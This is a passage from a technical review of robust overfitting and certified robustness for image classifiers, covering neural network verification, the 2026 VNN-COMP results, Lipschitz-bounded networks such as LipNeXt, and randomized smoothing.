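E[ ℓ(1; 2, 2) − ℓ(1; 1, 1) ] + E[ ℓ(1; 2, 1) − ℓ(1; 2, 2) ].

The first part is an ordinary overfitting gap, since both sets contain data perturbed in the same way and network 1 trained on only one of them. The second part can't be negative, because no perturbations harm network 1 more than those chosen against it. If the three losses are 0.3 on the training set, 0.8 on new data with perturbations aimed at network 2, and 1.0 on new data with perturbations aimed at network 1, the first part is 0.5 and the second is 0.2, which gives a total gap of 0.7. Bennouna and colleagues interpret the second part as a sign that the network has adapted too closely to the particular perturbations it trained on.

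Calling the first part an ordinary gap assumes that network 1 would also be the best fit if its perturbed training set were fixed. This holds for convex losses, such as that of logistic regression, but not necessarily for neural networks. The ordinary gap in the formula is also for perturbed data. Adversarial training therefore has at least as large a gap as ordinary training on those perturbed images, but the theorem doesn't compare it with ordinary training on clean images or show how the gap changes over time.

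Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, prove that robust overfitting can occur when every label is correct. Label noise could still explain why longer training does harm in some cases, because a network that trains for longer fits more mislabelled examples.

Their simplest case is linear regression, trained on unperturbed Gaussian inputs and tested under attack. Suppose the true weights have length 1, and split the error in the learned weights into a part of length a along the true direction and a part of length b perpendicular to it. The attacker may move a new input by up to ε, but only perpendicular to the true direction, so that the correct answer never changes. This can add εb to the size of the prediction error. The average squared error under attack is therefore

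a² + (1 + ε²)b² + ε b √(8(a² + b²)/π).

a and b matter equally without an attack, but b matters more under one. A penalty on the size of the weights shrinks b faster than it increases a, so it can help even without noise. When each input has twice as many numbers as there are training examples, the formulas give a = b = 0.5 for an exact fit, with an error of 0.500 without an attack and 0.766 with ε = 0.4. A penalty of strength 0.2 raises the ordinary error to 0.517 but lowers the error under attack to 0.746.

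Donhauser and colleagues found the same pattern in adversarially trained linear classifiers. Once a classifier withstood every attack on its training data, weakening the penalty further made it less robust on new data. Training for too long had the same effect. This happened even when the training perturbations never crossed the true boundary, so they could not act as hidden label noise. Flipping some training labels could improve robustness by preventing an exact fit, though a well-chosen penalty worked better. The proofs cover linear models with a penalty, while the evidence for early stopping and small neural networks is experimental.

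*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) examines which features a network loses late in training. Some features help identify several classes, such as wheels, which suggest a car or a truck and rule out a frog. Standard training labels give the correct class all the probability, so a wheel feature that raises the truck score on a picture of a car increases the loss. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels, although they would still help it under attack.

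To test this, Wei and colleagues measured how much each feature contributed to each class's score on attacked CIFAR-10 images, then compared the classes. The overlap between classes grew until the network reached its best robust accuracy, after 108 of 200 passes through the training data, and had shrunk considerably by the end. When the network was trained with softer labels, taken from another network's predicted probabilities, the overlap hardly shrank and robust overfitting was milder.

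This account fits the timing better than a shortage of data does, but the evidence is a correlation. Besides changing the use of shared features, soft labels discourage a network from fitting each example with full confidence, which could reduce overfitting by itself. The explanations are compatible, because many functions can resist attacks on the images in a small training set, and longer training can favour one that does worse on new images.

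### When a close fit is harmless

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, give conditions under which an adversarially trained vision transformer can fit its training data almost perfectly and remain robust on new data. This type of network divides an image into patches and weights them using a mechanism called attention. In their simplified model, one patch contains a signal vector μ that indicates the class, and the others contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per value. The signal-to-noise ratio is SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d), where d is the number of values per patch.

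The result requires N × SNR² to be large enough, where N is the number of training images, and the attack size τ per patch to be no more than a certain multiple of ‖μ‖. For small τ, attention learns to favour the signal patch. For moderate τ, the attack prevents this, attention stays nearly uniform, and the network behaves like a linear classifier. In both cases the training loss under attack becomes as small as desired, and robust error on new data is at most

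exp( −C × d × SNR² × (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² ),

where C is a constant. If the bound is 1 in 100 million without an attack, an attack half as long as the signal raises it to 1 in 100. Larger attacks can make the overfitting harmful.

The theorem also requires d to be at least of order N⁴/ε⁴, where ε is now the target training loss. With 50,000 images and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, each patch would have to contain about 6 × 10²² numbers. The theorem therefore shows what matters in a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that a real vision transformer will overfit harmlessly.

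### Remedies

Rice and colleagues compared early stopping with penalizing the weights, masking part of each training image, and blending pairs of training images and their labels. None of these methods did better than early stopping, and adding them to early stopping rarely helped much.

Bennouna and colleagues changed the training loss instead. Their holistic robust loss is the worst average loss over a set of distributions around the training data, and it has three parameters:

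- The perturbation set 𝒩 contains the changes an attacker may make to each input in use.
- The fraction α is the share of training examples that may be poisoned, for instance with false labels.
- The number r is an allowance for the training set being an unrepresentative sample.

The loss gives more weight to images on which the network does badly. The parameter r limits how far the weights can shift in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With r = 0.05, a kind of image that makes up 10 percent of the training set can receive up to 22 percent of the weight. With α = 0 and r = 0, the loss is the ordinary adversarial training loss.

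The guarantee applies if less than a fraction α of the n independent training examples is poisoned and the attacks used stay strictly inside 𝒩. With probability at least 1 − e^(−rn + O(1)), the holistic robust loss is at least as large as the expected loss on attacked new data, for all choices of weights simultaneously. The O(1) term doesn't grow with n or the number of weights, but it depends on the size of the space of possible examples. That space is vast for photographs, so the probability bound may be uninformative for realistic training sets. The guarantee covers only an average loss, not the classifier's answer at any particular input.

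In practice, training only approximates the worst perturbation of each image and the greatest possible loss, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the computed loss. In experiments, the training loss still stayed above the loss on attacked test images with high probability, and the method took less than 6 percent longer than standard adversarial training. The table shows Bennouna and colleagues' robust test errors on CIFAR-10.

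| Training | Lowest | At the end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.8% | 53.9% | 7.1 |
| With an ℓ1 penalty (absolute weights) | 46.4% | 53.0% | 6.6 |
| With an ℓ2 penalty (squared weights) | 48.6% | 55.2% | 6.6 |
| TRADES | 48.8% | 52.0% | 3.2 |
| Holistic robust loss | 47.8% | 49.6% | 1.8 |
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% | 0.2 |

(The article prints rises of 4.4 and 8.8 for the two penalties, which don't match its error rates.) The new loss removed most of the robust overfitting, but early stopping still gave a lower error. Bennouna and colleagues argue that the best stopping point may be hard to find because robust error changes steeply around it. This is a reason to prefer their loss when there are too few images to spare for a reliable validation set.

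Of the remedies that Rice and colleagues tested, only added data achieved a lower robust error than early stopping alone, and only at some points in training. They used semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled images to the training set. The improvement agrees with Schmidt and colleagues' theory. Robust error still varied widely from one pass to the next, even late in training, so a developer would need a validation set to find the points where it was lower.

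These error rates from 2020 are no longer the best available. The early-stopped CIFAR-10 network classified 56.8 percent of attacked images correctly, while the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.3 percent. Network designs and training methods also changed over those years, so we can't tell from these two figures how much of the improvement came from added data.

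## Guarantees computed from the network itself

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find more errors. A certificate has to cover every perturbation in its range, including untested ones, so it needs a proof.

The proof can start from the network's weights. A verifier computes limits on the scores the network can produce over a range of inputs. Developers can instead build a Lipschitz-bounded network, whose layers limit how fast the scores can change, and calculate a certified radius from its score gap.

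### Carrying a range of inputs through a network

Suppose a grocer uses a small network to decide whether a mango is firm enough to ship. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. From the softness s, the network computes

a = ReLU(10s − 7), b = ReLU(10s − 7.5), score = 0.2 + a − 2b,

and it answers "ship" if the score is positive, which is the case up to a softness of 0.82. One mango measures 0.7, but the measurement may be off by up to 0.1. Interval arithmetic replaces every number in the calculation with its lowest and highest possible value:

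| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 10s − 7 | −1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 |
| 10s − 7.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score | −0.8 | 1.2 |

The lowest score is negative, so this calculation does not prove that the answer is stable. But that score combines a = 0, which requires a softness of at most 0.7, with b = 0.5, which requires a softness of 0.8. No mango can meet both requirements, and the true score stays between 0.2 and 0.7. Interval arithmetic gives too wide a range here because it treats a and b as if they varied independently. The problem grows in a deep network because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

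Linear bounds keep track of the shared input by placing each neuron between two straight lines in s. For softness between 0.6 and 0.8, b is at most 2.5s − 1.5, the line through its values at the two ends. And a is at least 5s − 3.5, which is half of 10s − 7. Substituting these lines gives

score ≥ 0.2 + (5s − 3.5) − 2(2.5s − 1.5) = −0.3.

This bound is closer to the true minimum but still negative. Using 0 or 10s − 7 as the lower line for a instead would bring the bound back to −0.8. Modern verifiers adjust the slopes of these lines automatically to raise the bound.

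### Splitting into cases

The bound is still loose because each ReLU could be on or off, so the verifier can split the range of s at 0.7, where a switches on. Below 0.7, a and b are both 0 and the score is 0.2. Above 0.7, a equals 10s − 7 exactly, and b is at most 5s − 3.5. The terms in s cancel again, so the score is at least 0.2. The score is positive in both cases, which proves the answer is stable.

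| Method | Lowest score it allows for errors of up to 0.1 | Errors for which it proves stability |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.8 | below 0.06 |
| Linear bounds | −0.3 | below 0.07 |
| Linear bounds after one split | 0.2 | below 0.12 |

The true margin is 0.12, so one split is enough here. In larger networks, a verifier drops each case it has proved and keeps splitting the rest, a procedure called branch and bound.

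A verifier is sound if everything it claims to prove is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample, which is an input within the range that gets a different label. Interval arithmetic and linear bounds alone are sound but incomplete, and for the mango with an error of up to 0.1 they can only return "unknown". Splitting makes them complete, because once every ReLU is fixed as on or off within a case, the network is linear in that case and the verifier can compute its lowest score exactly.

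### Why complete verification is NP-complete

With n neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases. According to Brau and colleagues, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast for every network would therefore also give fast methods for many other hard problems, none of which has a known polynomial-time algorithm.

One of those problems is satisfiability, which means deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses, such as "p or q or not r", can each be set to true or false so that every clause is true. A network can encode this problem by treating each variable as an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For the clause above, the neuron ReLU(r − p − q) equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For each variable, ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) equals 0 when p is 0 or 1 and is positive in between. Any input that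 makes all these quantities zero is a solution, so a verifier that proves no such input exists also proves that the problem has no solution.

A complete verifier can therefore solve any satisfiability problem. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is no harder than the other NP-complete problems, because anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of test questions based on this kind of encoding in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each network has one hidden neuron per clause of the formula and two per variable. The organisers know in advance which formulas have solutions, so they can also use the questions to catch verifiers that give wrong answers.

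NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical questions are easier. The competition includes 186 questions about a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. In principle, each network has 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Three verifiers solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per question, because good bounds rule out huge numbers of cases at once.

### Results of the 2026 competition

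Eleven teams entered 13 verifiers in the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions about networks that ranged from about 100 weights to about 138 million. Each benchmark's average time limit was between 20 seconds and 20 minutes per question.

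The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It answered 94 percent of the questions (3,164), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write over two months, came second with 3,108 answers. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. Attacks therefore find most counterexamples, but most proofs need more than simple bounds.

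The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs that vary | Time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generation | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 17 min on average | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Small image classifiers | 0.6 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
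| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |

A network's number of weights is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove a guarantee. One question remained unresolved for networks with up to 68 million weights when only five inputs varied, while 40 of 200 remained unresolved for much smaller CIFAR-100 networks. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out every image for which simple linear bounds already give a proof, so these rates don't describe ordinary images.

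Results on whole test sets are more useful for judging a classifier. Ladner and colleagues report such results for networks trained with a loss that included bounds from interval arithmetic, which makes the networks easier to verify. The verifier α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 images.

| Images and change per value | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
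|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At 2/255, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one may be more robust. If all unanswered images were stable and correct, the wide network would reach 74.6 percent and the standard one 72.6 percent. The wide network's 1,433 unanswered images took nearly 17 days of computing time, if the verifier processed them one at a time.

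At 8/255, certified accuracy here is 35.5 percent, far below the 75.3 percent accuracy under attack of the best network in Bunzel's comparison. Failure to prove robustness that exists explains only part of this gap, since few images were left undecided. Training the networks to be verifiable also greatly reduced their accuracy, to about 57 percent even on clean images.

### Dividing the score gap by the Lipschitz constant

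A Lipschitz-bounded network can be given a guarantee without searching through cases. L must be the Lipschitz constant of the score function, because the label function's constant is infinite.

The certified radius is the lower bound on the margin given earlier, the score gap divided by √2 × L. If the two largest scores are 2.0 and 1.3 and L = 1, the radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. With L = 1, the scores can't move farther than the input does, and the shortest change that makes these two equal lowers the first by 0.35 and raises the second by 0.35, a distance of about 0.49.

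The √2 is specific to Euclidean distance. If distance is measured as the largest change in any single coordinate, for both inputs and scores, each score can move by the full Lr, so the formula has 2 in place of √2. The radius for the same scores is then 0.35.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to networks that label every pixel of an image. Each pixel has its own scores and its own certified radius. To flip several pixels, an attacker has to change several separate sets of scores, so the squares of their radii add up. If three pixels have radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.5 can flip at most two of them, because 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5². Sorting the pixels by radius and adding the squares from the smallest up therefore gives a lower bound on the share that stays correct. This took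 less than 0.1 seconds for a street scene of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

### Why ordinary training gives tiny radii

A developer can bound L by bounding each layer's constant and multiplying the results. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and ReLU has a constant of 1. If one layer doubles distances and the next triples them, the two together can increase a distance by at most a factor of six.

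The product can be far larger than the network's true constant, because different layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. If a network repeats this pair ten times, the product is 2^20, or about a million, while the true constant is still 1. For scores of 2.0 and 1.3, using the product instead of the true constant shrinks the certified radius from 0.49 to about 0.0000005.

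A better bound would solve only part of the problem, because ordinary training also produces functions that really are steep. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a score gap of 10.2, but the gap falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so no valid certificate for the ResNet could exceed that distance there. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

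### Layers with a constant of 1

To get a useful bound, developers build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product of the constants is also 1. They mostly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Because these matrices don't shrink distances, later layers don't need to restore them, and the bound can be tight.

There are several ways to keep a matrix orthogonal during training. A penalty in the loss pushes it towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. A formula can instead turn any weights into an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, for instance, the weight can be an angle t by which the layer rotates its input, so every value of t gives an orthogonal matrix. Another option is to change the update so that each training step moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

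Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use this last method in *LipNeXt*, which is also the name of their network. An exact update requires a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation, but the steps in large networks are small enough for a short approximation. The approximation introduces small errors, so after each pass through the data they replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

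An image network also has to combine information from neighbouring positions. Most do this with convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with opposite edges of the image joined, preserves all distances only if one of its weights is 1 or −1 and the rest are zero. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some features by one position in each direction and mixes them with orthogonal matrices. It replaces ReLU, which erases negative values, with a function that takes the absolute value of some features and leaves the others unchanged.

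A constant of 1 makes a network certifiable, but the radii are useful only if the score gaps are large. With L fixed, the network can't enlarge its gaps by multiplying all its scores by 1,000, so it has to move the boundary away from the training images. One suitable loss is

max(0, √2 × L × ε − score gap),

where the gap is the correct class's score minus the largest other score. It is zero only if the image is correct and has a certified radius of at least ε. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the gap has to reach 0.20, and for ε = 1 it has to reach 1.41. Other losses subtract a similar amount from the correct class's score before computing the usual cross-entropy. LipNeXt uses one that concentrates on the classes that come closest to winning.

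### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with BRONet, which Lai and colleagues published in 2025. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10, with radii measured in Euclidean distance. Some networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Weights | Artificial images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
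|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without artificial images, the larger LipNeXt is more accurate than the smaller one on clean images but has lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute declines of this kind to robust overfitting. Adding artificial images helped, as it did for adversarial training. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percent certified accuracy, so further gains from data would soon require much larger training sets.

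The radii are small. If a change of 36/255 is spread evenly over all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, each number changes by about 0.65 of a brightness level out of 255. A certificate for 108/255 covers every change of up to 1.95 levels per number. Each network does better on the distance it was trained for. The largest LipNeXt achieves 55.8 percent at 108/255, while the standard network in the verification results achieved 66.0 percent for changes of up to 2 levels per number. However, LipNeXt's certificates also cover a change of 108 levels to a single number, and the other network's do not.

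On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius, so each certified accuracy has its own clean accuracy.

| Network | Weights | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet with artificial images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
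| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The reported improvement over earlier work is 8 points at radius 1 and 3 points at radius 36/255. But BRONet with artificial images comes within 0.5 points of this result at 36/255, using less than a twentieth of the weights. An experiment on 400 ImageNet classes provides stronger evidence for scaling. Making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent, though making it deeper stopped helping after 64 layers.

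Even the best of these networks is far less accurate than an ordinary one. By Bunzel's figures, the best ordinary ImageNet network is about 91 percent accurate, compared with 57 percent for LipNeXt. For an image of 150,528 numbers, a common input size for ImageNet networks, a Euclidean radius of 1 again allows a change of only about 0.66 of a brightness level per number if the change is spread evenly.

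### Fog, rotation and camera movement

One objection to all these certificates is that a ball of small pixel changes doesn't describe the corruptions that occur in camera images. For example, blending 10 percent white into a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image raises every pixel value by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a Euclidean change of about 2.8, more than six times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 table, but people would still recognise an object through haze this light.

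Verifiers can instead work with a formula for the corruption. If t is the density of a simple uniform fog, the foggy image is

(1 − t) × original image + t × white.

Every pixel is a linear function of t, so a developer can add the formula to the network as an extra first layer. The network then has one input, t, and the verifier can apply linear bounds and splitting over the range from 0 to 0.1. The proof covers every fog density in that range without having to cover every other image at the same pixel distance.

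Rotations are harder because pixel values don't change linearly with the angle. MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, covers small movements of a camera in a room. Its developers compute the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take during the movement, and the verifier has to prove that the label holds for every image between these limits. Many of these images could not come from any camera position, because the limits let each pixel vary independently. The movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees in either direction. At 0.0005 degrees per proof, covering a full degree of rotation would take 2,000 proofs.

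When no simple formula describes a corruption, a generative network can model it instead. In another competition benchmark, a network that produces slanted versions of handwritten digits feeds them to a classifier, and the task is to prove that the classifier labels all of them correctly. The proof doesn't apply to real slanted digits that look different from the generated ones. Likewise, a certificate for the uniform fog formula doesn't cover real fog, which thickens with distance. These methods answer the objection for corruptions that developers can model well, but someone has to test the corruption model against real images.

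### Rounding errors

The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A score that is positive in exact arithmetic can come out negative, or a verifier can compute a bound that is slightly too favourable. The rounding errors are much too small to matter for most inputs, but an attacker can look for inputs where they matter.

Some implementations contain larger errors. The power method, a common way to estimate how much a matrix stretches vectors, approaches the true value from below. Suppose a layer stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1.9. If the method starts with equal weight on both, its first estimate is 1.95. With 20 such layers, the product of these estimates is small enough to make the certified radius 65 percent too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the value from above, because stopping these early can only make the radius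 too small.

Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in a published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified a network as robust on 98.42 percent of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than this figure allowed. The low-precision arithmetic used to train LipNeXt raises a similar concern. If each of 32 layers had a Lipschitz constant of 1.004 instead of 1, the true bound would be about 1.14 and the claimed radii would be 14 percent too large.

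Verifiers make mistakes too. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. α,β-CROWN gave one, and another verifier gave 955, which its developer attributes largely to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The totals combine wrong answers with missing counterexamples, so they don't show how many proofs were false, and only a false proof would give a developer unjustified confidence in a classifier.

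Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one verifier could correctly prove that no counterexample existed while another received credit for finding one just outside the input range. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the range. If the network's output meets the condition only to within 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but can't overturn another verifier's proof.

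Some tools already account for rounding in their bounds. PyRAT, which came third, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to output proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding is therefore a reason to distrust a particular implementation, but it doesn't rule out sound certificates.

### Attention

Transformers process an image or text as a list of vectors, called tokens. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights that depend on products of the tokens. Because of these products, standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

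Suppose the layer has three tokens, the single numbers x, R and −R, and every learned weight equals 1. When x is close to 0, the layer's output for x changes (2R² + 1)/3 times as fast as x. This factor is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, and no single number bounds it for every R.

Real images have limited pixel values, which keep the Lipschitz constant finite for a given network, but the resulting bound may be far too large to use. Replacing the product of two tokens in the attention layer with their negative squared distance also gives a finite constant, but the known bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt leaves out attention. It takes its overall layout from LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz-bounded network, and its simple way of mixing neighbouring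 positions is inspired by newer networks influenced by transformers.

Verifiers do not need a global Lipschitz constant because they bound the attention layer only over the relevant range of inputs. The 2026 competition included two vision transformers for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 1/255 per input value. They have two and three layers, at most 76,000 weights, and accuracies of about 60 and 62 percent on clean images. LipNeXt, which does not use standard attention, has up to 2 billion weights. For now, certificates can be computed from the weights of large networks only if those networks do without standard attention. Randomized smoothing does not have this restriction because it certifies by sampling and uses only the network's predictions.

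## Guarantees obtained by sampling

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier out of an existing one. To classify an input, the new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the existing classifier on each copy and returns the label with the most votes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how far an attacker can move the input without changing that label.

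### The radius from a flat boundary

Let f be the network and ε Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each number of the input. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the largest P[ f(x + ε) = c ].

Suppose the network labels a share p of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat", where p is more than one half, and the boundary of the cat region is flat. The noise has a standard deviation of σ in the direction of the boundary. If the boundary is at distance d, a copy stays on the cat side with probability Φ(d/σ), so p = Φ(d/σ) and

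d = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

At the boundary, half of the copies fall on each side, so the vote changes there. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the distance is about 1.16.

Ford and colleagues used this formula to predict how near a network's closest error is, and that prediction holds only if the boundary is flat. For the smoothed classifier, the formula gives a valid radius whatever the shape of the boundary, because a flat boundary is the worst case. The noisy copies of x and of an attacked input x′, at distance r from x, form two overlapping clouds. The cat region has to contain a share p of the first cloud. The attacker does best if the region contains as little as possible of the second, so it should consist of the points most typical of x compared with x′. For Gaussian noise, that comparison depends only on how far a point lies along the line from x to x′. The worst cat region is therefore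 everything on the near side of a plane perpendicular to that line.

With this worst region, the share of cat votes at x′ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, an attack of length 0.5 can lower the share no further than 91 percent, and an attack of length 1 no further than 63 percent. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone, because the boundary might be flat.

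With more than two classes, the radius is

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the shares of the leading class and the runner-up. If the shares are 0.6 and 0.1 and σ = 0.5, this gives 0.38. The simpler formula treats all the other votes as if they went to one rival, and gives only 0.13.

The result is closely related to the Lipschitz certificates. Cohen and colleagues note, drawing on later work, that smoothing turns any network into one whose score Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Dividing the score by this constant gives the same radius, 2.33/2 = 1.16, without specially built layers.

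### Bounding the share of votes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound. The procedure has four steps:

1. Classify a few noisy copies, for example 100, and pick the class with the most votes.
2. Classify N new noisy copies and count the votes k for that class.
3. Find the value of p at which k or more votes would occur with probability α. This is the lower bound.
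4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The votes in step 2 have to be new. A class may have won the first vote by luck, and counting the same votes again would include that luck in the bound.

If all N votes agree, the bound is easy to derive. The probability of N votes out of N is p^N, and setting this equal to α gives

p ≥ α^(1/N).

However stable the classifier is, this limits the radius. The table uses α = 0.001.

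| Votes, all for one class | Lower bound on p | Largest radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in votes adds less to the radius than the one before. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes (Cohen and colleagues give a rough figure of 100,000), and 5σ takes 24 million. Extra votes help even less when the vote is not unanimous. If 99 percent of the votes go to one class and σ = 0.5, the certified radius rises from about 0.99 with 1,000 votes to 1.145 with 100,000, and it cannot exceed 1.163 with any number of votes.

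The bound assumes that the noise is independent from one copy to the next. If a programming error made a system repeat the same 1,000 noise patterns 100 times each, 100,000 unanimous votes would give a calculated radius of 3.81σ, although the 1,000 independent votes support only 2.46σ. The noise must also be unknown to the attacker, who could otherwise look for an input on which those particular patterns produce a majority for the wrong class, even if most other noise would give the right one. Drawing new noise for every input prevents this.

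### What the certificate covers

If the procedure returns a class and a radius, then with confidence 1 − α the smoothed classifier gives that class everywhere within that radius of the input. This confidence refers to the random draws for a single input, so certifying 10,000 images at α = 0.001 could produce up to ten invalid certificates on average.

The original network has no such guarantee. Suppose it labels everything within 0.5 of a CIFAR-10 photograph "dog" and everything else "cat". Noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves the photograph by about 28, so the network labels practically every noisy copy "cat". The smoothed classifier therefore labels the photograph "cat", with a certified radius of 1.91 from 100,000 votes. The original network labels the same photograph "dog", and its label changes at a distance of 0.5. A developer who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the original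 network to save time has no guarantee for the deployed network.

A running system only approximates the smoothed classifier. In use, Cohen and colleagues take a smaller vote and abstain unless one class leads clearly, so that a returned label differs from the smoothed classifier's label with probability at most α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, their system abstained on 12 percent of images with 100 votes, 4 percent with 1,000 and 1 percent with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this rule to cause abstentions, because near the edge of the certified radius the leading class may keep only slightly more than half of the votes. The certificate is still valid in such cases because it covers changes of label but not abstentions.

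### Accuracy and computing time

The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. An ImageNet photograph of 150,528 numbers with σ = 0.5 moves by about 194, while the certified radius is at most 1.91 with 100,000 votes. A network that has seen only clean images may do badly on such copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same noise. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. Their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet show both effects:

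| Radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
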